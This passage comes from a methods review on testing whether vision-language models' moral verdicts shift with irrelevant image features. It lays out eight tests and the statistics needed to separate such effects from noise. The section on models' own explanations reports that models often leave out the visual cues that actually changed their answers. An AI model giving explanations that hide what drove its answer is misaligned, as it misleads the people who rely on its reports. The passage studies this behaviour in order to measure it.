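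The details the game adds may also be morally relevant. They show how the assistant looks and how the human detective reacts. One model's explanation for its refusal mentioned the detective's visible discomfort. Someone who thinks an android might have feelings could also reasonably take its behaviour as evidence of them. A model that refuses to shoot in the game may therefore be responding to reasons that the written version left out.

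In the same study, Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the model's role, separately from that of text or images. They rewrote the prompts so that the model no longer played the android but said which option it preferred as an observer. They compared the two roles for seven models in the five conditions of the table, which gives 35 comparisons. Eighteen differences were significant, and 13 remained so after Holm correction for the number of comparisons. The models favored shooting more often as observers in five of the 13 and less often in eight. With the written version, the rate at which Gemma favored shooting rose from 38.1% as the android to 91.5% as an observer, while o3's fell from 87.3% to 50.0%.

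### The same scene with a different background or layout

Both studies contain material for a better test of incidental features. In the Quantity set, Yang and colleagues drew each combination of dilemma and numbers five times, varying the background and the characters' positions. The moral choice is the same in all five drawings, so if the verdict changes between them, the background or the positions may be responsible. Yang and colleagues report that verdicts were less consistent across repeated trials with images than with text, but they describe those trials as having identical inputs. They do not report how often a new background changed the verdict.

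Li and colleagues also varied how they presented the screenshots. Normally the model saw the latest 16 in one picture, as a four-by-four grid, but in a further test it received them as separate pictures. With the written version plus images and dialogue, Gemma shot the assistant in 4.2% of answers with the grid and 90.7% with separate pictures. In the full game chapter, Mistral Small 3.2's shooting rate rose from 39.0% to 75.4%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 almost never shot in either case.

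Showing 16 screenshots in one grid or as 16 separate pictures has no bearing on whether it is right to shoot an android. But the grid also shrinks each screenshot and blurs the subtitles, so the separate pictures may show details that the model could not see in the grid. Li and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the grid keeps the whole situation in view, while a long series of pictures draws attention to the last one. Repeating the test with screenshots of the same size and sharpness in both layouts would show whether the arrangement itself changes the verdict.

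## Which tests separate sensible use of context from spurious sensitivity?

A model may change its verdict after an edit to a picture because the edit changed something morally relevant, because the model reacted to something irrelevant, or because the case was so close that almost any edit would have changed the verdict. No single test can separate these explanations, but eight tests together largely can. Researchers developed several of them for questions with no moral content, such as whether a review is favourable. No published study appears to have run all eight on moral verdicts about pictures.

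An invented example shows how the tests work together. Suppose researchers have 400 photographs of everyday acts, each with a sentence or two of text, like the wallet case. They make three altered versions of every photograph:

- The incidental edit adds something like rubbish on the street.
- The placebo edit redraws a patch of pavement without adding anything.
- The relevant edit changes a fact that should reverse the verdict. In the wallet photograph, for example, the owner now holds out a twenty-dollar note to the woman.

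Two models judge the originals and all the altered versions, and the researchers count how often each edit flips a verdict:

| Edit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 60 of 400 (15%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Placebo | 40 of 400 (10%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Relevant | 300 of 400 (75%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |

The other results show why it would be a mistake to conclude from the results for incidental edits alone that B has far better judgment than A.

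### Test 1: Ask people whether the feature is relevant

Before querying any model, researchers need to know whether their edits are incidental to the moral judgment. They can show people both versions of a photograph and ask whether the difference gives any reason to judge the act differently. These raters should not know the hypothesis, because someone who knows that the researchers want rubbish in the photograph to be irrelevant may just agree.

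Existing studies do only some of this. Shaw and colleagues reviewed their moral distractors themselves. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and two reviewers checked a sample of 100. Both thought every post in the sample preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed all five checks.

They also distinguished edits that only restate a dilemma from edits that add something to it. In one addition, the narrator admits, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". A model that then blames the narrator more may be responding sensibly to new evidence, so a reversed verdict after that edit is not clearly an error.

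Raters can also catch edits that failed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, altered pictures, for example by giving a peacock three legs. Two annotators labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept only those that both labelled as intended. The same check would catch rubbish that looks like a pile of autumn leaves.

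But people's opinions about relevance are not always right. Mock jurors found people with untrustworthy faces guilty more often, so raters may share the bias that researchers are looking for in a model. Asking raters for a reason is therefore better than checking whether their own verdicts change. Raters may also disagree with each other. In the first experiment of *Discerning What Matters*, people compared two answers to a moral question, and an average of 72% sided with the majority.

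Researchers should also return to this test after they have the models' answers, because if nearly every model changes its judgment after the same "incidental" edit, the edit may not be incidental. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested 40 open vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture, and examined 837 questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the official answer. A separate model, which saw neither the official answers nor the other models' answers, judged the official answer wrong on 722 of them, and a person who checked a sample mostly agreed.

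### Test 2: Change only the incidental feature

The next step is the invariance test, which compares each model's judgment of the original photograph with its judgment after the incidental edit. The name comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering. One CheckList test replaced the place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial system failed this test in 20.8% of cases.

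Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A model f is counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)),

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if the feature had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. In the wallet case, z is the clean street and z′ is the dirty one. When Z is a person's race or sex, the condition is the same as counterfactual fairness, an established definition of fair treatment by an algorithm.

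The equation must hold in each case, so a harsher verdict in one case cannot offset a more lenient one in another. It also assumes that nothing else in the picture has changed, which is only approximately true of real edits.

A model can pass because the edit was too weak. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning, added visual noise to pictures and checked the edited pictures before querying any model. The noise must be strong enough to make a pass meaningful without destroying the evidence a model needs. Likewise, a small rubbish bag in a corner might be too little to matter, while a large heap might hide the owner's hands.

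Passing a test with one feature is also weak evidence that a model will pass with others. Mohammad and Younis found no reliable relationship between how much a model depended on the surrounding scene and how much it depended on text in the picture. A model that ignores rubbish in the picture could still change its verdict because of a red cross in the corner.

### Test 3: Change something that matters

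A model that ignores pictures will pass every invariance test. Researchers therefore also need a matched sensitivity test, in which they change something relevant in the same photographs and check whether the verdict changes in the direction they predicted.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran what they call a directional expectation test on sentiment-analysis software. They added insults such as "You are lame" to tweets addressed to airlines and checked that the software did not rate the tweets as noticeably more positive. Google's system failed 34.6% of the time.

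*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents a related method, the contrast set, which is a group of small variations on one test question, most of which change the correct answer. In one example, the model must judge whether a sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face is true of a pair of photographs. The variations change the dogs to cats, change the number of dogs, or swap in a similar photograph that makes the sentence false. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every variation right. Performance fell by up to 25% on some of the ten datasets tested.

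Such designs are especially useful for vision-language models. According to *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), models can largely solve many visual tests without using the pictures, because some scenes are more common than others. For instance, a person is usually on a horse rather than under it, so a good test includes pictures of both.

In the invented example, the text is the same in every version, so a model that used only the text would never flip. Model B comes close to this, keeping 97% of its verdicts when the facts in the image change in ways that should reverse them. Because it barely responds to the image, its low flip rate on incidental edits is not evidence of good judgment. LLaVA-1.6 7B may be a real example, since its verdicts hardly changed when ticks and crosses appeared.

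Sensitivity alone is not enough either, because a model that answered by tossing a coin would change its answer about 200 times for each kind of edit. Model A does much better, with 300 changes after relevant edits and 40 after placebo edits.

Even so, some of A's 300 flips may be incorrect. If A condemned an acceptable act, then approved of it after an edit made it wrong, its judgment flipped but was mistaken both times. Only changes in the expected direction should count. The relevant edits should also be about as large and noticeable as the incidental ones. Otherwise, the difference between 300 and 60 might partly reflect how much of each picture changed.

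Gardner and colleagues note that such tests can show that a model makes mistakes but cannot prove that it will get the next variation right. They also recommend writing the variations without looking at a model's answers. If researchers choose edits that they already know one model gets wrong, the results will reflect that model's quirks more than the behavior of models in general.

### Test 4: Use neutral pictures and placebo edits

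The placebo edits change model A's verdict 40 times, although they add nothing to the scene. If the incidental edits would have tipped about as many cases merely by altering the picture, then

60 − 40 = 20

flips, or 5% of the cases, remain for the rubbish to explain. Most of A's 60 flips may therefore be due to general fragility. All 60 could still be errors, but keeping rubbish out of the picture would not prevent most of them. The subtraction also does not identify which 20 flips the rubbish caused.

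When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to judge the same Reddit posts more than once, the models gave differing answers to 4% to 13% of them. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The change in point of view therefore affected the verdicts, while the trivial edits had no clear effect of their own.

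Mohammad and Younis tested two models with placebo edits to pictures, redrawing patches of background. These edits typically shifted the log odds of an answer by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 when they erased the object the question was about. The placebo effect was about a tenth as large, but a shift of 0.4 can raise a probability from 50% to 60%, which is enough to flip a close verdict.

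Different controls rule out different explanations. Redrawing the pavement shows whether traces of the editing software affect the verdict. Adding a stack of plain cardboard boxes the size of the rubbish heap shows whether any large new object would have the same effect. When the picture is a separate attachment, using a neutral photograph shows how much of the effect comes from simply having a picture.

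*Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) describes another control, a picture of random noise with the same average colours and colour variation as the original. The model still receives the same number of image tokens, but the picture shows nothing recognisable. However, a model may react to the noise because it is an unusual input.

A poorly matched control can make a feature's effect look larger than it is. Mohammad and Younis erased objects from 100 pictures, but an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of them, perhaps because of shadows or other traces. Leaving out those 20 reduced the average measured effect of the surrounding scene from 0.274 to 0.228. Wang and colleagues ran their ordinary pictures through the same image generator as the altered ones, because otherwise a model could have responded to signs that a picture was artificial.

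### Test 5: Ask factual questions about the scene

The verdict may have changed because the model inferred different facts about what happened. The researchers can check this by asking factual questions about both versions of each photograph, such as whether the owner agreed to the reward or whether the woman hid the money. They should use separate conversations, because answering these questions first could influence the verdict.

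Suppose that in 35 of model A's 60 flips, at least one factual answer changed too. Those changes are warranted only if the edited picture supports the new belief. To check this, the researchers can ask the same questions of new raters, each of whom sees only one version of a photograph. Suppose the raters' answers shift in the same direction as A's in 9 of the 35 cases. In the other 26, the raters see no more evidence for the new belief with the rubbish than without it, so A's change of belief is unwarranted.

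A model can also overreact to real evidence, for instance if its estimate of the chance that the owner objected rises far more than the raters' estimate does.

A reasonable belief must also support the new verdict. In 3 of the 9 cases, A might correctly infer that the city rarely collects rubbish there, but that has no bearing on the act. In the other 6, the rubbish bags might hide a gesture that showed the owner's consent, so the raters also become less sure that the act was acceptable. A's new verdicts in these 6 cases may be sensible. Because these edits were not incidental, the researchers should remove the cases from the invariance test. They should also check the 340 cases where A did not flip, since some of those edits may have hidden evidence that A ignored.

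This leaves 54 unwarranted flips:

| What happened in model A's 60 flips | Cases | Was the new verdict warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| A formed a belief that the picture did not support | 26 | No |
| A formed a reasonable belief that had no bearing on the act | 3 | No |
| No factual answer changed | 25 | No, unless the questions missed a relevant belief |
| A formed a reasonable belief that supported the new verdict | 6 | Yes, provided the change was not too large |

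Even when a model's factual belief and its moral verdict change together, the belief may not have caused the new verdict. Researchers can test this by stating the disputed fact in the text that accompanies both versions of the image. If the two verdicts then agree, the changed belief probably explains the original difference in verdicts.

Answers to factual questions can mislead because models sometimes report what is usual instead of what the picture shows. When Wang and colleagues asked how many legs were visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock, a model answered "2". They also gave models up to 32 solved examples with other pictures. With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model rose by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that broke the usual pattern, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The model could often use the visible evidence but had relied on what is usual.

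This tendency is common. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that wrong answers about altered pictures often matched what people would normally expect of the object. In several subject areas, models kept making such mistakes even when they could compare the altered picture with the original. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on deliberately counter-intuitive pictures and also found that they struggle to rely on what the image shows.

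A wrong factual answer therefore does not prove that a model failed to detect something in the picture. The factual questions are still useful for model B. If B correctly reports that the owner is holding out the money but never changes its verdict, it detects the relevant fact but does not use it.

### Test 6: Withhold the picture and list the facts

In this test, people write a fixed list of the relevant facts in each case, such as who owned the money, how much the woman kept and whether the owner agreed. The model then judges the case from the list without seeing the picture.

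The list provides a reference point that the invariance test lacks. If the model answers "not wrong" for the clean street and "wrong" for the dirty one, either picture could have influenced it. If the model also answers "not wrong" when given the list, the dirty street is the more likely cause. If it answers "wrong", the pleasant, clean street may have made it more lenient.

The researchers can then show the model the list with each version of the picture. If the two verdicts still differ, uncertainty about the listed facts is unlikely to be the reason.

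Giving every model the same fixed list of facts is stricter than Yang and colleagues' caption condition, in which each model wrote its own description of the picture. If a model misread the scene, the mistake would appear in its description and could influence the verdict.

But the list may omit a relevant fact. A photograph might show that the owner looks frightened, and a model would be right to change its verdict because of this. Models can also answer differently just because the same content comes in another format. If the list leads to one verdict and both versions of the picture lead to another, the format or a missing fact is a more likely explanation than the rubbish.

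### Test 7: Put the same feature in a case where it matters

Rubbish on the pavement has no bearing on the wallet case, but rubbish on the floor of a flat can be evidence about how well a man is looking after a toddler. Adding similar rubbish to both kinds of photograph shows whether a model takes this difference into account. Three invented results illustrate the possibilities:

| Rise in the probability of "wrong" when rubbish appears | Childcare cases | Wallet cases | Likely explanation |
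|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 12 points | 1 point | It responds mainly where rubbish is relevant |
| Model D | 12 points | 11 points | It links rubbish with wrongdoing in general |
| Model E | 1 point | 1 point | It mostly ignores rubbish |

Models C and D look identical if researchers test only the childcare cases, and C and E look identical if they test only the wallet cases. The earlier sensitivity test cannot replace this comparison because it changes a different feature. A model might respond correctly when the owner holds out the money and still treat rubbish as a sign of bad behaviour in every case.

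Veitch and colleagues make a related point about ordinary prediction. They discuss software that predicts a film's star rating from a written review and changes its prediction when a romance actor's name replaces a comedy actor's. Whether using genre this way is reasonable depends on what the prediction is for. Their mathematics can describe a model's dependence on a feature, but people have to decide whether that dependence is spurious.

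The two sets of cases need to be similar in other ways. Rubbish may be more noticeable in a small room than on a wide street, and a verdict near 50% moves more easily than one near 99%.

### Test 8: Ask a question that is not moral

Finally, the researchers can use the same two pictures to ask about something the rubbish does not affect, such as whether the wallet is leather or fabric. If those answers change as much as the moral verdicts do, the effect is not specific to moral judgment.

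Shaw and colleagues suggest that the shifts they found might be a case of "expression leakage", in which the emotional tone of irrelevant material carries over into a model's response. Researchers could test this by also asking for a non-moral opinion, such as whether the woman's coat is attractive. If rubbish makes the model more negative about the coat as well as her behaviour, but does not affect its answer about the wallet's material, a general negative tone is a plausible explanation.

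Mohammad and Younis used a similar control in their research on objects. After erasing an object from a picture, they asked whether it was there, then asked about an unrelated object that was also absent. They calculated

reliance = error rate on the misleading question − error rate on the control question.

Both questions are about the same edited picture, so comparing the answers helps separate the effect of the scene from a general tendency to answer "yes".

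The control question should be about as difficult as the moral one. If a model assigns 99% probability to the wallet being leather, that answer is unlikely to change, so its stability would not show that the rubbish affects only moral questions. If the rubbish also affects answers to non-moral questions, the change in the moral verdict is still unjustified.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

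When asked why it changed its verdict, a model can give a sensible explanation that leaves out the feature that affected its answer.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They added cues that pointed towards the right or the wrong answer, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one of the objects. When a cue changed a model's answer, they used GPT-4.1 to check the model's written reasoning for an acknowledgement that it had relied on the cue.

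Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering mentioned using the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than cues in the text. They rarely, if ever, mentioned the effect of a thicker box or an object's left or right position.

Models may also be more likely to acknowledge a cue when using it seems reasonable, as Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest. When the models classified birds as water birds or land birds, all of them sometimes said they had used the background. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, none acknowledged relying on the person's gender, although many mentioned it in their reasoning. If Balasubramanian and colleagues are right, a model would be especially unlikely to say it condemned the woman because of rubbish on the street.

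Those experiments did not ask moral questions, and they used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more open about their reasons. But a model that explains a moral verdict may be imitating the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the "facsimile problem" raised by Haas and colleagues.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts changed when models were asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. When models appeared to check their conclusions under all three ways of asking, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they did no such checking. Difficult cases may lead to both more checking and less stable verdicts.

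Researchers can still use a model's explanations to decide what to test. If an explanation mentions that the owner looked upset, they can ask raters whether the owner does look upset, and then state the owner's reaction in the text. Sometimes a model's reasoning supports one answer but its final answer is the opposite, which is a sign that something else may have affected the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that this happened less often with visual cues than with text.

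### How to interpret the results together

| Pattern of results | Most reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Blind raters identify a good reason to judge the edited case differently | The edit was not incidental, so a changed verdict may be correct |
| Few flips after either incidental or relevant edits, as with model B | The model makes little use of the pictures, and its stability is not evidence of good judgment |
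| About as many flips after placebo edits as after incidental ones | The verdicts are generally fragile, with no clear effect of the incidental feature |
| More flips after incidental edits than after placebo edits, and many correct flips after relevant edits, as with model A | The model uses the pictures, but the incidental feature probably affects some verdicts too |
| A factual answer changes with the verdict, the picture supports the new belief, and the belief justifies the new verdict | The model is probably making sensible use of context |
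| A factual answer changes with the verdict, but the picture does not support the new belief | The model has misread the scene or drawn an unjustified conclusion from it |
| The verdicts still differ when the text states all the relevant facts | The feature probably affects the verdict in some other way, unless the list left out a relevant fact |
| The feature changes verdicts where it is relevant but not where it is incidental | The model distinguishes between the two kinds of case |
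| The feature changes verdicts equally in both kinds of case | The model has a general association between the feature and wrongdoing |
| Answers to equally difficult non-moral questions change just as much | The picture has a general effect on the model's answers, and the moral verdicts are still unreliable |

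## How much change is more than noise?

Some of a model's verdicts would change even if nobody edited the picture. Researchers need to know how much the verdicts vary when the picture stays the same before they can attribute a change to the rubbish on the street.

### Why an absolute shift is never zero

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "wrong" with the clean street and the dirty one, but each measurement of that probability contains random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One measurement might come out at 43% and the other at 49%. The difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the signed shift averages zero over many cases. The absolute shift ignores the sign, so its average is

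2 × 5 / √π ≈ 5.6 points.

If noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rubbish has no effect, the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 5.6 points. With more cases, researchers would only estimate this average more precisely, so a test of whether it is above zero would give a tiny p-value even though the rubbish had no effect.

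The simplest safeguard is to measure the unedited case twice, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan studied whether further training changes how models behave, and asked each version of a model every question twice. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected by chance.

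Subtracting the noise level from an absolute shift understates a real effect. If the rubbish raised the probability by 5 points in every case, the average absolute shift would rise only from the noise level of 5.6 points to 7.0. Squared differences are easier to correct. They average 50 from noise alone and 75 with the real shift, so subtracting the noise leaves 25, the square of the 5-point shift.

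Shaw and colleagues calculated probabilities directly from the logits, so repeating an identical prompt should have given nearly identical numbers. This kind of random noise therefore probably explains little of the absolute shifts they found. But a model can also respond to trivial changes in its input, which repeating the same prompt does not measure.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

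Many researchers set the temperature to zero so that the model always writes its most probable answer. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, temperature enters the calculation only after the model has computed its logits:

P(answer) = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all possible answers),

where z is an answer's logit and T is the temperature. A new wording or a redrawn patch of pavement changes the logits themselves, and no setting of T prevents that.

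Temperature zero can make a small change look larger, because when two answers are almost equally likely, a shift of a few percentage points in their probabilities can reverse the model's printed answer.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1, as temperature zero does, triples the variance between questions. Miller recommends using the probabilities directly or, where that is impossible, averaging several answers to each question.

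Identical prompts can produce different answers even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that tiny rounding errors, which vary with hardware, can swap the order of the two most probable tokens. Researchers should therefore run the edited and unedited pictures on the same system, ideally in the same session.

### How often harmless rewording changes a text verdict

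Two text-only studies provide measured baselines. Oh and Demberg used 50,000 dilemmas in which the model chooses who will die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. They reworked the prompt without changing the dilemma, for example by reversing the order of the options, separating the sections with different symbols, or phrasing an instruction as a question ("Can you respond with one word only?"). They used eight formats with two sets of option labels ("Case 1" and "Case 2", or "(A)" and "(B)"), for 16 prompts in all.

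| Model | Average flip rate, "Case" labels | Average flip rate, letter labels | Same choice under all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.61% |

Tossing a coin would produce a flip rate of 50%. Llama 2's rate reached almost 97% with one prompt because the model was responding to the answer labels rather than the people in the road. It usually chose "Case 1" with the original wording and always chose "(B)" with the new one.

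The last column looks especially bad partly because a dilemma counts as inconsistent if even one of its 15 comparisons flips. If Llama 3.1's flips had been independent, only about 2% of its choices would have stayed the same across every prompt. Nearly 13% did, which suggests that the flips were concentrated in particular dilemmas.

Some of those dilemmas offered no good reason for a stable preference. When the two groups differed only in sex, Llama 3.1's answers were inconsistent across wordings in 70% of cases on average, compared with 16% when the choice was between people and pets. If a model has no preference between men and women, the wording may determine its answer.

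Oh and Demberg also tested cases with an obvious answer, in which the car either kills people or spares them. Llama 3.1 was right 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, but it was right under every prompt in only 64.5% of cases. Random sampling may have caused some of the flips, because they used a temperature of 0.6 and did not compare repeated runs of the original prompt. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

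Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge each of 2,939 unaltered Reddit posts three times at a temperature of 0.4, choosing from five verdicts about who was at fault. They took the most common of a model's three answers as its original verdict, then collected one verdict on each altered post. Trivial edits flipped 7.9% of verdicts when they removed a sentence, 6.9% when they changed a minor detail and 8.1% when they added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about unusually warm weather.

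The average flip rate for these edits falls within the range of the models' disagreement with themselves, but the two figures measure different things. The noise figure counts a post if any of three answers differs from the others, while the flip rate compares one new answer with the most common of the three. If a model wavers between two verdicts on a post, a single new answer will differ from the most common one only a third to two-thirds as often as three answers fail to agree. The third column of this table makes that adjustment:

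| Model | Posts on which three answers disagreed | Noise expected in one new answer | Flips after trivial edits | Flips after moving the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 19% |

On this estimate, the trivial edits changed some verdicts for every model except perhaps DeepSeek. The flips went about equally in both directions, so they seem to reflect general fragility rather than a bias. Some edits may also have removed real evidence. For example, one deleted the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image.

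The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 posts, in which the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate part of the prompt. GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers to a repeated prompt but changed the most verdicts in this test. So a model can answer a repeated prompt consistently and still change its verdicts when researchers set up the question differently.

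Flip rates also depend on how undecided a model was to begin with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for 15 verdicts on each of 200 posts and found that the more a model's answers varied before any edit, the more often edits flipped its verdict. A set of photographs may contain easier or harder cases than these studies did, so researchers have to measure the noise in a model's verdicts on those photographs instead of relying on the studies' flip rates.

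### Flip rate, signed shift and McNemar's test

Flips in opposite directions add to the flip rate but cancel out in the signed shift. In the invented test on 400 photographs, adding rubbish flipped 60 of model A's verdicts. Suppose 42 of them changed to "wrong" and 18 changed to "not wrong". Then

flip rate = 60 / 400 = 15%,

signed shift = (42 − 18) / 400 = 6 points.

If the split had been 30 to 30, the flip rate would still be 15%, but the signed shift would be zero. The model would be just as unstable, but it would show no tendency to judge more harshly near rubbish.

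McNemar's test is a way to check whether such a tendency could be due to chance. It sets aside the 340 verdicts that stayed the same, because they give no information about direction. If the edit favours neither verdict, each of the 60 flips is like a coin toss, and the expected split is 30 to 30. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 24² / 60 = 9.6.

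Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and a value of 9.6 or more about 0.2% of the time, so the tendency towards "wrong" is probably real.

The test can detect small changes because it compares two verdicts on the same photograph. Suppose the rubbish raised the share of "wrong" verdicts from 40% to 46%. If those percentages came from two separate sets of 400 photographs, the difference would not be statistically significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

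Researchers can separate the effect of the rubbish from the effect of editing the picture by applying McNemar's test to the photographs with rubbish and the placebo versions, instead of comparing each with the original.

### Ten pictures are not thousands of observations

McNemar's test assumes that the 400 cases are independent. That would be a poor assumption if the researchers had only ten photographs and paired each with 40 texts. One photograph might contain a blurred shape that looks like a weapon, and that shape could affect all 40 verdicts involving the photograph, so those verdicts would repeat much of the same information.

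Shaw and colleagues used ten pictures of each kind. Pairing ten pictures with all 687 low-ambiguity scenarios gives 6,870 responses. The intraclass correlation measures how similar responses to the same picture are, as the share of all the variation that comes from differences between pictures. The design effect then shows how much this similarity reduces the value of the data:

design effect = 1 + (687 − 1) × 0.02 = 14.7,

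6,870 / 14.7 ≈ 467.

The correlation of 0.02 is assumed, not measured in the study. If it is right, the 6,870 responses give about as much information as 467 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would give only about as much as 99.

Adding scenarios hardly helps, because with ten pictures and a correlation of 0.02, even an unlimited number of scenarios would be equivalent to at most 10 / 0.02 = 500 independent responses. Using 100 pictures with 69 scenarios each would take almost the same number of model calls and be equivalent to about 2,900 independent responses.

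Ignoring the repeated pictures would make the standard error, the typical size of the error in an average, too small. In an invented example, individual shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and ten unpleasant pictures shift verdicts by 1 point more than ten neutral ones. Counting every response as independent gives a standard error of about 0.17 points, which makes the difference look very unlikely to be due to chance. Including the design effect raises the standard error to about 0.65 points, and the difference could then easily be due to chance. The main text of Shaw and colleagues' paper does not mention any adjustment for repeated pictures, so its smallest p-values may overstate the evidence.

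Real evaluations have the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

The usual solution is to treat the pictures as a random factor, meaning a sample from the larger set of pictures that the researchers could have used. A simple version of the model is

shift = overall effect + picture effect + scenario effect + remaining noise.

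The picture effect accounts for each picture's own influence, such as that of the blurred shape. The estimate of the overall effect then reflects how much the results might differ with ten other pictures. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* recommends this approach in psychology whenever researchers want their conclusions to apply to new stimuli as well as new participants. A rougher alternative is to average the responses to each picture and compare the averages for the ten unpleasant pictures with those for the ten neutral ones.

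The wording of the question can also add noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats both test items and prompt wordings as random factors, because error from using a single wording does not shrink as researchers add items. In two applications, standard errors calculated without such sources of variation were 53% to 70% too small. The paper does not treat the choice of model as random, because researchers usually choose particular models on purpose and want to know about those.

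Including random factors in the analysis does not make the pictures representative. Even a correct analysis of very unpleasant pictures supports conclusions about other very unpleasant pictures, not about ordinary visual clutter.

### Many tests, and claims of stability

Liu and colleagues tested 23 models on 13 moral topics, which makes 299 combinations. If a symbol in the corner did not tend to push verdicts either way, testing each combination separately at the 5% level would still produce about 15 significant results by chance.

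The Bonferroni correction guards against false positives from running many tests by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With three p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.04, all three pass Holm's method, but only the first passes Bonferroni. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language model evaluations, includes corrections for multiple tests.

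Another error is to treat a non-significant result as proof that a model is stable. Placebo edits flipped 40 of Model A's verdicts. Suppose 22 changed to "wrong" and 18 to "not wrong", a signed shift of 1 point. McNemar's statistic is 0.4, so the shift is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 3.6 points, so a shift of 3 points is still plausible.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence of stability. The researchers first choose the largest shift they would consider unimportant, say 3 points in either direction. They can claim stability only if the whole 90% interval lies within that range. In the example it does not, so they would need more photographs, about four times as many to halve the width of the interval.

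The margin should depend on how the model will be used. A 3-point shift might not matter in a classroom discussion but could affect thousands of decisions in content moderation. Researchers need to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick one just wide enough to pass. Kaplan used a 5-point margin but acknowledges not choosing it before taking the measurements.

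The signed shift can meet an equivalence criterion even when many judgments flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A claim of stability therefore also needs a limit on the flip rate, set relative to the rate when the model judges the same photographs twice.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Someone testing a model can try 20 wordings in an afternoon and report the one with the largest effect. Messing cites a re-analysis of research that used language models to label text. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt that gave the desired result. Honest researchers can also bias their results, though less severely, if they keep adjusting the prompt until the results look sensible.

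Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting the verdicts, researchers publish their pictures, edits, prompts and models, the direction of the effect they expect, their main measure and how they will handle refusals. They can still explore the data afterwards if they label those analyses as exploratory. In the disgust research, several striking effects from small samples disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments in larger, preregistered studies.

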